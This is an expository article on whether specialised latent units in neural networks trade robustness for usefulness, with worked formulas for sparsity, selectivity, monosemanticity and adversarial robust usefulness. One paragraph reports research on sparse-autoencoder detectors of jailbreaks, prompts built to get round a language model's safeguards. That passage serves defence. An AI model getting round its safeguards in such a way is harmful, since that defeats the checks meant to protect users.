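# Do highly specialised latent units trade robustness for usefulness?

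## What does it mean for a unit to be specialised, useful and robust?

A machine-learning model that works on photographs, text or measurements turns each input into a list of numbers, called a code, and computes its answer from that code. The code is a learned representation because training, rather than an engineer, determines what each number stands for. A latent unit is one position in this list. Some units respond to almost everything, and others to very little. It is natural to suspect that the narrow ones predict well on clean data but fail on corrupted data.

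An image classifier might be given a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn and have to identify its main subject. The photograph enters the network as 150,528 numbers, because it is usually 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, reduces these over about fifty layers to 2,048 numbers in its next-to-last layer. A final step multiplies each of the 2,048 by a weight for "spaniel", adds up the results, does the same for every other class and picks the class with the highest total. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) define the representation as the activations of the next-to-last layer, with a linear classifier on top. Each of the 2,048 numbers is a latent unit. One unit may increase when the photograph shows long ears, while another may increase for no reason that a person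 can name.

Latent units need not be neurons. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) separates neurons, the native coordinates of a layer, from learned features, which come from decomposing the layer afterwards. Both are coordinates of a learned code. Experiments on specialised units cover several families of model, which differ in what the code has to achieve:

- A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples, and its code has to make the label easy to read off.
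- An autoencoder learns without labels. An encoder compresses the input into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. A variational autoencoder, as *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024) explains, learns a probability distribution over codes instead of a fixed code.
- A restricted Boltzmann machine has a visible layer for the data and a hidden layer for features, with connections between the layers and none within them. *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2016) describes the job of the hidden layer as to "extract and explain" the statistical features of the data.
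- Sparse coding keeps a dictionary of patterns and describes each input with as few of them as will rebuild it. *Maximal Dependence Capturing as a Principle of Sensory Processing* uses a common form of the rule: minimise the total activity of the dictionary elements while the error of the rebuilt input stays under a set limit.
- Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar codes to two altered versions of one example, and different codes to different examples.
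- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations of an existing network as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers use it mostly to interpret language models.

### Three senses of "specialised"

An input-sparse unit depends on few of the model's inputs, for example a handful of pixels. A class-selective unit responds much more to one class of examples than to the others. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept, such as long ears, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Four imaginary units in the photograph classifier show how a unit can have one of these properties without the others.

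| What the unit responds to | Input-sparse | Class-selective | Monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in a small patch at the top of the frame | Yes | No: sky, snow and white walls occur in every class | Arguable: one concept ("bright patch") or three |
| Signs of a spaniel, added up over the whole frame | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spaniels and also lawns, in a dataset where only spaniels sit on lawns | No | Yes | No |
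| Long ears on any animal, anywhere in the frame | No | No | Yes |

Real networks contain units like the ear detector. *Linking in Style* (2024) turned single units of an image classifier up and down and drew the resulting pictures. It found units for colour, legs and ears, some of them common to several breeds of dog. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) found single neurons in simple networks that were specialised and monosemantic. Each came to represent a feature that predicts the target only within one cluster of the data.

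The number of concepts a unit responds to depends on how finely we divide concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) applied a second sparse autoencoder to the features found by a first. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A unit is therefore monosemantic only relative to a particular list of concepts.

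The sparsity of a code is also different from the selectivity of a hidden unit. If one unit is always on and all the others are always off, every example has a very sparse code, yet the active unit responds to everything. Goh, Thome and Cord (2010), in *Biasing Restricted Boltzmann Machines to Manipulate Latent Selectivity and Sparsity*, thus treated selectivity and sparsity as two quantities that a designer can adjust.

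### Useful, and robust against what?

A unit is useful when its response predicts the label or target on undisturbed data, even if the network doesn't depend on it. The ear unit may predict "spaniel" well while the final step gives it almost no weight, or while other units carry the same information. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) tests this difference. Linear classifiers fitted to a network's activations rank highly selective units as the most important, and removing those units shows whether the network relies on them.

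A unit's robust usefulness is how useful it remains after the worst allowed change to the input. Other kinds of disturbance require different tests, and a unit can pass one test but fail another.

A worst-case perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen by an attacker to do the most damage. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's error. Projected gradient descent repeats this step many times under a cap on the total change. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) set the cap at 16 of the 255 levels of each colour value. An average-case perturbation, such as blur, noise or fog, does not depend on the model. To test these, Leavitt and Morcos used two standard collections of corrupted images, one with 15 types of corruption and one with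 19.

Input deletion removes some of a model's inputs, as when a leaf covers part of a camera lens or a sensor fails. A model's robustness to deletion can differ from its robustness to noise. *Predictive coding with spiking neurons and feedforward gist signaling* tests a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. The network recovered a cleaner digit when noise covered the whole image, but when a patch masked about 10% of the image, it reproduced the digit with the patch still on it.

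Ablation and retraining do not change the input. Ablation switches the unit off, which makes its own usefulness zero by definition, so we measure how much the whole network's performance falls. The fall may be small even if the unit is specialised. In *Shannon observables* (2025), training made a network's information about digits more redundant across neurons, which is consistent with neurons being specialised but supported by others.

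One test of robustness is whether a unit with the same role appears again after retraining with another random seed or another sample of data. Scientists who want to interpret a unit need it to reappear because, as *Predictive variational autoencoder for learning robust representations of time-series data* points out, nobody can interpret a representation that changes each time it is learned from the same data. Such changes often happen. In *SALVE* (2025), ten autoencoders with the same architecture but different seeds learned ten distinct sets of latent units. Roles can recur even when individual coordinates do not. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares four sparse-autoencoder dictionaries for a physics model. A broad, non-selective role appeared in all four. The main selective role passed every control test in three, and an auxiliary selective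 role did so in only one. Four runs are few, but we would expect this pattern if specialised roles were less reproducible.

### The claim in testable form

The testable claim is that, within a single model, more specialised units are more useful on clean data but lose more of that usefulness when the data is perturbed.

Specialised units trade robustness for usefulness only if they are both more useful and more fragile than other units. If they are more fragile but no more useful, specialisation is a defect. It improves usefulness without reducing robustness if they are more useful but no more fragile. The loss of usefulness has to be measured as a share of its starting value, because a useful unit has more to lose. A unit whose correlation with the label falls from 0.6 to 0.3 loses six times as much as one that falls from 0.1 to 0.05, yet each has lost half.

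The restriction to one model matters too. A network with many selective units and a network with few use different codes, so a comparison between them may not hold for single units within either. The claim also has fifteen versions, because there are three senses of "specialised" and five disturbances, and any version may be true while another is false. For example, if specialised units are more fragile, ablating one should harm the network more than ablating a less specialised unit, and specialised units should reappear less often after retraining.

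The argument that highly specialised units trade away robustness is that they lack backup cues. A spaniel detector that depends on one patch of fur fails when a leaf covers the patch, whereas a detector that also uses the ears, muzzle and tail can do without any one of them. Training does not reliably make networks use several cues. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images in which shape and colour each determined the label completely. Colour was far easier to recover from the trained networks than shape, and in some layers shape was harder to recover than before training. Such a network has little to fall back on when colour becomes unreliable.

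Later evidence from language models supports the claim that specialised units are fragile, but not the claim that they are useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built detectors for harmful requests that users had disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Detectors that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar jailbreaks but distinctly worse on new ones, while dense detectors, which used all of the network's raw activations, were nearly perfect on both. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training data. The narrow detectors were therefore both less robust and less useful, but the comparison is not clean, because the two kinds of detector differed in the type of input as well as the number.

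The argument against the claim is that units that read fewer pixels are harder to attack. An attacker who can change every pixel slightly can give a unit that adds up a thousand pixels a thousand small pushes in the same direction, but only ten to a unit that adds up ten pixels with similar weights. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), handwritten-digit classifiers trained on attacked images put weight on a small number of strongly predictive pixels. Ordinary classifiers also used many weakly predictive pixels, which made them more accurate but less robust. In this case the broad detector is useful but fragile, the reverse of the claim. *On sparse connectivity, adversarial robustness, and a novel model* (2020) reports record stability against attacks on images of house numbers, without any training on attacked images, from neurons with only a few connections each. Those neurons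 also used unusual minimum and maximum operations, so the stability can't be attributed to sparse wiring alone.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) makes a similar argument about monosemantic hidden units, which each carry one feature. In its theory, an attacker can disturb only the features present in the input when units are monosemantic, but can also disturb absent features when units mix features.

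Both arguments can be right, because backup protects against missing or noisy inputs, while a small target protects against an attacker who coordinates many small changes. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) found that networks with lower class selectivity performed better on corrupted images but worse under attack. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) reports a result on single units that concerns usefulness more than specialisation. In its spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, the neurons with the most information about the class changed their responses least under attack. If this holds in other networks, useful units are not generally fragile, and any extra fragility has to come from specialisation itself.

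### Where the claim comes from

The claim draws on two lines of research that both go back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). That paper concluded that the meaning in a network lies in the space of activations as a whole more than in any individual unit. It also showed that a change to an input too small to see could switch the network's prediction arbitrarily.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. To test this, they altered each training image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still did well on unaltered, correctly labelled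 test images, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

The finding has held up outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), discouraging such features reduced performance on familiar data by 2 to 12%, while keeping them reduced accuracy by 8 to 33% on most datasets once the data shifted. A "feature" in this work is any function from the input to a number. A latent unit therefore counts as a feature, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) treats each unit of the representation layer as one. But the definition doesn't specify how specialised a feature is, so this work supports the idea that useful features can be fragile and leaves open whether specialised ones are more so.

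Research on single-unit selectivity, by contrast, began with specialisation and turned to robustness late. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that "cat neurons", active only for pictures of cats, were no more important to the network than neurons with no obvious preference. Leavitt and Morcos then controlled selectivity during training and tested the networks on disturbed inputs. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) uses the statistics of neurons' activity to select informative subsets, but does not measure each neuron's effect on the error.

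No paper appears to state the full claim. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues come closest in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), where they write that shared representations "offer greater resilience" and that specialised ones encode information more efficiently. This is background to their study of how a network's starting weights lead to specialisation, and they do not say what the resilience is against. They also note that specialised representations can reduce catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one, so specialisation would protect against that disturbance.

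*Optimal encoding in stochastic latent-variable Models* (2018) reports that, in large restricted Boltzmann machines, the hidden units whose parameters most affected the model's fit encoded simple features, such as small local patches of an image, while less important units encoded complex features. The narrow units were therefore both important and sensitive, although the sensitivity was to changes in the model's parameters, not in its data.

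## How is a unit's specialisation measured?

A unit can be specialised in one sense but not in another, so each sense needs its own measure. Input sparsity is measured from the unit's weights, class selectivity from its responses to labelled examples, and monosemanticity from what the examples that activate it have in common.

### Counting a unit's inputs

We could count the inputs whose weights are not zero, but trained weights are almost never exactly zero, as *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2019) points out. The participation ratio solves this by counting an input for less when its weight is small:

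PR = (Σw²)² / Σw⁴

Here w is the unit's weight for each input. The ratio is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and 100 if the unit has 100 equal weights. Its maximum is the number of inputs. If the inputs vary independently and by the same amount, the ratio is the effective number of inputs that contribute to the unit's variation.

In 2016, *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* applied this measure to a machine with 400 hidden units, trained on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The average ratio fell during training to about 78, a tenth of the number of pixels, although nothing in the training penalised dense weights. Some researchers report the inverse, 1/PR. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025), the inverse was close to 1 for units with localised weights and close to 0 for units with spread-out weights. The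 inverse hardly changed when training started from different random weights, so the data appear to determine whether a unit becomes input-sparse.

Weights describe only the units that connect directly to the input. For a deeper unit we can use the gradient, which is the change in the unit's response for a small change in each input. The gradient differs from image to image, so we average the ratio over many images. Neither version accounts for how much an input varies. For example, a large weight on a corner pixel that is always black changes the ratio but not the unit's behaviour.

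A unit's measured specialisation also depends on how we describe the input. The networks in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and a solution to this task has weights that rise and fall in regular waves. Such a unit's weights span nearly every input but contain only a few frequencies, so its participation ratio is high over the inputs but low after a Fourier transform rewrites the weights as a sum of waves.

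The ratio can also hide many small weights behind a large one. Suppose a unit has one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.1. Its participation ratio is only 3.9, yet an attacker who shifts every input by the same small amount gets about 91% of the effect from the small weights. Hoyer's index, from *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, is better at detecting them, because it uses the sizes of the weights as well as their squares:

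Hoyer = (√N − Σ|w| / √Σw²) / (√N − 1)

N is the number of inputs. The index is 0 when all weights have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The unit with 99 small weights scores 0.25, which is much closer to the dense end.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria. One criterion is that moving some weight from a large entry to a small one should reduce sparsity. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met all six. Hoyer's index failed one because its value changes slightly if we duplicate the whole list of weights. The participation ratio fails a different one because it stays the same when we add inputs that the unit doesn't use. For a unit with ten equal non-zero weights, the ratio is 10 whether the image has 100 pixels or 10,000, while Hoyer's index rises from 0.76 to 0.98. The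 ratio therefore measures how many inputs the unit uses, and Hoyer's index measures how concentrated the weights are relative to all the inputs available.

### Comparing responses across classes

The class selectivity index compares a unit's mean response to its favourite class, m_max, with its mean response to all the other classes, m_rest:

SI = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

For a unit whose responses are never negative, the class selectivity index runs from 0, when the unit's mean response is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit responds to only one class. A value of 0.33 means that the unit's mean response to the class it responds to most is twice its mean response to the other classes, and 0.5 means that it is three times as large.

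Suppose a unit's mean responses to four classes are 8, 1, 1 and 1. Its index is (8 − 1)/(8 + 1), or 0.78. A unit with mean responses of 4, 4, 0 and 0 has an index of (4 − 1.33)/(4 + 1.33), or 0.5, although it splits the classes cleanly in two. A unit with mean responses of 4, 4, 4 and 0 scores 0.2, although it identifies the fourth class perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that a unit with a little information about many classes would have a low index. They chose the index partly because it is differentiable, which allowed them to use it as a training penalty.

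Lifetime sparseness needs no labels. It measures how unevenly a unit responds across n individual inputs, where r is the response to each:

S = (1 − (mean of r)² / mean of r²) / (1 − 1/n)

The measure is 0 if the unit responds equally to every input and 1 if it responds to only one. On the class means above, the first two units score 0.73 and 0.67, so the gap between them nearly closes. However, the measure can't distinguish a class from an arbitrary collection of images. With ten equally common classes, a perfect detector of one class scores about 0.9, and so does a unit that responds to a random tenth of the images.

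*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) reproduces a simpler version, the share of inputs to which a unit responds. The average of this share over all units equals the average share of units that respond to an input. A sparse code therefore has narrowly tuned units on average, even if one of them responds to every input.

We compute precision and recall from individual examples instead of means. We choose a threshold and treat every response above it as a detection. Precision is the share of detected examples that contain the class or concept. Recall is the share of all examples of the class or concept that the unit detects. Both range from 0 to 1 and depend on the threshold, so a unit can have near-perfect precision at a high threshold while missing almost every example of the concept.

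In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that units in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, often score high on one measure of specialisation and low on another. In one late layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most. One unit scored 0.9 on the index and 0.97 on precision for Monarch butterflies, yet only 8% of the Monarch images activated it more strongly than every non-Monarch image. No unit they tested scored higher on this stricter measure.

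Martin's thesis, which used small networks, contains a more extreme case. One unit had an index of 1.0 and a precision of 1.0 for a handwritten digit because the few images that activated it all showed that digit, but it stayed inactive for nearly all the other examples of the digit. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), when training pushed the index up strongly in one network, precision no longer rose consistently with it. The paper suggests this may be because a unit can reach a high index just by being inactive most of the time.

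Martin proposed maximum informedness to penalise both kinds of error. It is recall plus specificity (the share of examples from other classes that stay below the threshold) minus 1, at the threshold that gives the highest total. The score is 1 if some threshold separates the class perfectly, and the nearly silent digit unit scored less than 0.01. But when a class is rare, a unit can score highly even if most of its detections are wrong. An AlexNet unit scored 0.82 for Monarchs, which made up 1,241 of 721,536 images, yet more than 99% of the images above its best threshold showed something else.

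The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between networks. In Martin's experiments, the selectivity index was highest on average in networks trained on handwritten digits, while precision and informedness were highest in networks trained to distinguish iris species. Average informedness fell from 0.90 to 0.72 as the networks grew from 20 to 400 hidden units, but size had no clear effect on the selectivity index. No later study appears to have repeated either comparison on current image networks.

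If a concept covers only part of an image, we can apply the same measures to pixels. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) use the term "detection accuracy" for recall and "activation coverage" for precision. They also report intersection over union, which is the area covered by both the response and the concept divided by the area covered by either. Earlier work used only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues found that lower activations could match different concepts, so a unit may seem specialised because we have examined only its strongest responses.

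### Latent variables with known factors

Researchers often test variational autoencoders on artificial images generated from known factors, such as shape, size and position. Eastwood and Williams proposed two scores for this case in 2018. They train a predictor to recover each factor from the latent units, then record how important each unit is for predicting each factor.

Disentanglement measures how close a unit comes to serving only one factor. It is 1 minus the entropy of the unit's importances across factors. Entropy measures how evenly the importances are spread, and is scaled here to a maximum of 1. A unit that serves one factor scores 1, and a unit that serves all factors equally scores 0. With two factors, a unit with 90% of its importance on size and 10% on position scores 0.53.

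Completeness measures how much a factor depends on a single unit. It is 1 minus the entropy of the factor's importances across units. If two of ten units encode horizontal position equally and encode nothing else, each has a disentanglement of 1, but the factor's completeness is 0.70. Disentanglement measures how specialised a unit is, but completeness also matters for robustness because a low value means that other units may provide backup.

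Both problems appear in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (Shi, 2026). Factors with few values, such as shape and scale, tended to merge into one latent unit, which lowers disentanglement. Continuous factors, such as position, sometimes spread over several units, which lowers completeness. Shi also notes that researchers have not agreed on a common metric for disentanglement. The disentanglement and completeness scores require known factors and depend on the kind of predictor. They do not measure how accurately the units predict the factors, so a nearly useless unit can have a disentanglement of 1. Eastwood and Williams therefore report prediction error separately.

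### One concept or several?

Semantic consistency is the simplest measure of monosemanticity. It is the share of a unit's activating examples that belong to the most common class among them. This is the unit's precision for that class, so only classes count as concepts. A unit that responds to long ears scores 0.33 if its activating examples are equal numbers of spaniels, rabbits and donkeys, even though long ears are a single concept.

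An embedding-based score avoids class labels. It uses a separate image encoder to compare the images that activate the unit, and averages their similarity:

Σ a_i a_j s_ij / Σ a_i a_j

The sums run over pairs of images. Each a is the unit's response to an image, scaled from 0 to 1, and s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two images' encodings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The maximum score is 1, but the practical minimum depends on the encoder. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, and 0.07 for DINOv3, which is trained on images alone. A unit that responded at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3.

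An activation-coherence score proposed in July 2026 needs neither labels nor an encoder. Each image gets a list of the SAE features that activate above their training averages. For two images that both activate the unit, the overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list. The unit's score is the average overlap across up to 1,000 such pairs and ranges from 0 to 1.

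For SAEs trained on DINOv3, the correlation between coherence and the older, embedding-based score exceeded 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. For CLIP it fell as low as 0.22, which fits the idea that the encoder distorts the embedding-based score. The two scores also ranked some individual units differently. A unit that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a coherence of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a unit that responded to islands and musical instruments, but the embedding-based score ranked the first unit higher.

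Coherence depends on what usually appears with a concept as well as on the concept itself. A detector for bird wings scores well because beaks and feathers usually appear with them. A detector for the colour red might score badly, since red cars and red apples have little else in common. A unit that responds to both spaniels and lawns could score well if the two always appear together.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how well single units separate labelled concepts in language models. They first listed the 80 units with the highest mean response to each concept and counted the overlap. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, all four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features. This test is coarse because a unit may respond to several concepts at clearly different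 strengths.

Their finer measure uses the whole distribution of a unit's responses to each of k concepts. They take the entropy of the pooled distribution, subtract the average entropy of the k separate distributions, divide by log₂ k and take the square root. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. On DBpedia, a set of 14 types of encyclopaedia entry, the average score was 0.405 for Gemma's own neurons, 0.621 for the smaller SAE and 0.680 for one with 65,000 features. The order was the same on all five datasets.

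However, separation isn't quite the same as responding to one concept. A unit that responds to four concepts with strengths near 1, 2, 3 and 4 can score 1. A unit that responds strongly to one of 14 types and equally faintly to the other 13 scores only 0.31. If its response to the other 13 is exactly zero, a special rule raises the score to 1. The same rule gives a score of 1 to a feature that fires only once in the dataset, so rare features may account for part of the SAEs' advantage.

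### The same units on different measures

A hypothetical dataset has 100 images of each of the digits 0, 1, 5 and 7, with 100 pixels per image. Four units give equal weight to each pixel they read, and respond with 1 or 0. Each unit's precision and recall are for its best class.

| Unit | Participation ratio | Hoyer | Selectivity index | Lifetime sparseness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
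| Reads one pixel, bright in half the images of every digit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reads the whole image, responds to every 7 and nothing else | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the whole image, responds to a single odd-looking 7 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reads ten pixels, responds to the top bar of every 5 and 7 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The one-pixel unit is as input-sparse as possible but has no class selectivity, while the detector for 7 is highly class-selective but not input-sparse. A unit that recognises only one image can have the same selectivity index as the detector for 7. The bar detector responds to one concept, but its index is mediocre because two digits share the bar.

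### Which measure suits which form of the claim?

For input-sparse units, the participation ratio suits tests that delete inputs or add random noise, because it reflects how much of a unit's variation comes from each input. Hoyer's index is better for worst-case perturbations that can change every input.

For class-selective units, the selectivity index allows comparison with the experiments of Leavitt and Morcos, who calculated it on clean images. Recall or informedness is also needed to identify units that almost never respond. Recall is especially relevant to ablation, because switching off a unit that is already at zero changes nothing.

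Measuring specialisation by class selectivity also makes the usefulness half of the claim partly circular. A unit with high informedness predicts its class well by definition, so we learn little from finding that such units are useful. Input sparsity doesn't have this problem, because the participation ratio and Hoyer's index use no labels.

For monosemantic units, the separation score suits data with labelled concepts, and activation coherence suits data without them. Coherence scores are comparable only within one SAE, because they also depend on how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. For variational autoencoders with known factors, disentanglement shows which units are specialised, and completeness indicates whether other units encode the same factors.

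## How are a single unit's usefulness and robustness measured?

For worst-case perturbations, researchers still measure usefulness and robust usefulness with the definitions that Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019.

### Usefulness with and without an attack

Suppose there are two classes, with a label y of +1 for one and −1 for the other. We shift and rescale the unit's response f(x) so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean data. The unit's usefulness is the average product of label and response:

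usefulness = E[y f(x)]

E stands for the average over the data. If the two classes are equally common, this is the correlation between response and label. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit whose average response is the same in both classes. A unit with a negative value becomes useful if we reverse the sign of its response.

Robust usefulness replaces each product with the lowest one an attacker can cause:

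robust usefulness = E[min y f(x + d)]

The minimum is over every allowed change d, and the attacker may choose a different d for each input. The rescaling is the same as on clean data. A useful unit is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative, because the attacker can then make the unit point to the wrong class on average.

With more than two classes, we can set y to +1 for one class and −1 for all the rest. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* also defines features class by class, and counts a feature as non-robust if an attack makes it correlate with a different class. But comparing one class with all the rest usually splits the data unevenly, which lowers the maximum usefulness. A unit that responds with 1 to every member of its class and 0 to everything else has a usefulness of 0.6 if the class makes up a tenth of the data, and 0.2 if it makes up a hundredth.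 The test data should therefore contain as many examples of the class as of all the others combined.

A fragile unit is not always useful. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the definitions to the next-to-last layer of three small networks that distinguish drones from other objects. They repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with strong attacks. For one network, the classifier trained on the relabelled images did no better than chance, even on test images altered in the same way. They concluded that training can produce features that are neither robust nor useful. The biomedical work of 2026 found fragile features that were useful, so we have to measure usefulness case by case.

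### The formula for a linear unit

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out robust usefulness for a unit that is a weighted sum of its inputs. Let a be the list of weights, and let every input have a mean of 0. If σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum a·x, the rescaled response is f(x) = a·x/σ. The derivation has four steps:

1. Changing the input from x to x + d adds a·d/σ to the response, so y f(x + d) = y f(x) + y(a·d)/σ.
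2. The first term does not depend on d, so the attacker only has to minimise the second.
3. If the attacker may use d, the attacker may also use −d. The lowest possible value of y(a·d) is therefore the same for both labels. It is −ε‖a‖\*, where ε is the largest allowed size of d and ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of the weights.
4. Averaging over the data gives the result:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖\*/σ

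The dual norm is the largest value of a·d that the attacker can reach with a change of size 1, so it depends on how we measure size. If each input may change by at most ε, the attacker moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, and the total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most ε, the attacker changes each input in proportion to its weight, and the total effect is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights, √Σa².

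For example, suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 10 and a usefulness of 0.3, and ε is 0.5. The absolute weights sum to 7, so the first attacker removes 0.35 and leaves a robust usefulness of −0.05. The Euclidean length is 5, so the second removes 0.25 and leaves 0.05. The unit is therefore robust against only the second attacker. A comparison of narrow and broad units depends on how ‖a‖\*/σ changes with the number of inputs.

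The label does not appear in the second term, so a linear unit's loss does not depend on its usefulness. Suppose two units with usefulness 0.8 and 0.4 each lose 0.2, which is a quarter of the first unit's usefulness and half of the second's. Measuring loss as a share of usefulness makes the less useful unit look more fragile, although the attack reduced both by the same amount. Comparing units of equal usefulness avoids this problem.

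Goh plotted usefulness against robustness for a set of linear features that separate trucks from frogs in small photographs. The features that picked up fine detail were both less useful and less robust, so this set showed no trade-off. To get a useful but non-robust feature, Goh had to build one. The first method was to add up many non-robust features that were each nearly useless.

The second method mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one, and it exposed a flaw in the definition. Suppose one unit has a usefulness of 0.6 and loses 0.1 under attack, while another has a usefulness of 0 and loses 2. If they are uncorrelated and read different inputs, an equal mixture has a usefulness of 0.42 and, under a limit on total squared change, a robust usefulness of about −0.99. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust even though the attack barely affects its useful part. A polysemantic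 unit could be such a mixture.

Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation. If the features had been mixtures, an attack would have reversed only the useless part, and the new classifier would have learned to associate the robust part with the wrong class. But when they relabelled the images by a fixed rule, the classifier sorted 43.7% of ordinary test images into the correct one of ten classes.

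### Nonlinear units under attack

The effect of each input on a nonlinear unit varies from image to image, so there is no single list of weights to put into the formula. We have to search for the worst change to each image. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured a unit's sensitivity as the largest change in its response within a small ball around the image. They averaged this over images and divided by the standard deviation of the unit's responses to clean images:

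sensitivity = E[max |f(x + d) − f(x)|]

For a linear unit, this is exactly the term ε‖a‖\*/σ. For any other unit, it is the most usefulness an attack could remove. The true loss may be smaller, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the label. If a spaniel detector already outputs zero for a photograph of a spaniel, an attacker can only raise its response, which does no harm. To measure robust usefulness, we run the same search but only in the direction that lowers usefulness.

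Guo and colleagues compared the sensitivity of network units to small attacks with that of 21 recording sites in monkey visual cortex. In an ordinary ResNet-50, these attacks changed a unit's response by more than ten times its standard deviation on average. The monkey sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive still. A small perturbation could also make a site respond as strongly to its least preferred category as to its most preferred one, so its class selectivity on clean images did not extend to slightly altered ones. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with monkeys.

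Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, point out that robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. Suppose one unit responds to long ears plus a fragile texture, and another to long ears minus the same texture. An attacker can easily change either unit's response, but the texture cancels out when the final step adds the two responses. Conversely, if a thousand units each change slightly in the same direction, the total can change a great deal. The robustness of a system still depends partly on its features. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) derives an upper limit on the gap between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack from the usefulness of the non-robust features, so the gap must be small if those features contribute little.

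The term "sensitivity" is also used for different measures. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measures how much each neuron's output changes when an attack targets the network's final answer. A fragile neuron can score low if the attack works through other neurons. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) bases sensitivity on the smallest change to a neuron's output that makes the network misclassify. This is closer to ablation because it changes the neuron's output directly rather than the network's input.

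### Corruption and missing inputs

Measuring robustness to average-case perturbations requires no search. We run the same images through the network with and without corruption, and correlate the unit's two sets of responses. We can also recalculate E[y f(x)] on the corrupted images to see how much usefulness remains. Both methods also work if we delete inputs instead of corrupting them.

Correlation does not detect a proportional drop in a unit's responses. If fog halves them all, the correlation is still 1, although the final step now receives half the signal. The normalised variance in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) does detect the drop. It is the average variance of the unit's response across altered versions of one image, divided by the average variance across different images. A score of 0 means that the alterations have no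 effect, and 1 means that they change the response as much as switching to a different image does.

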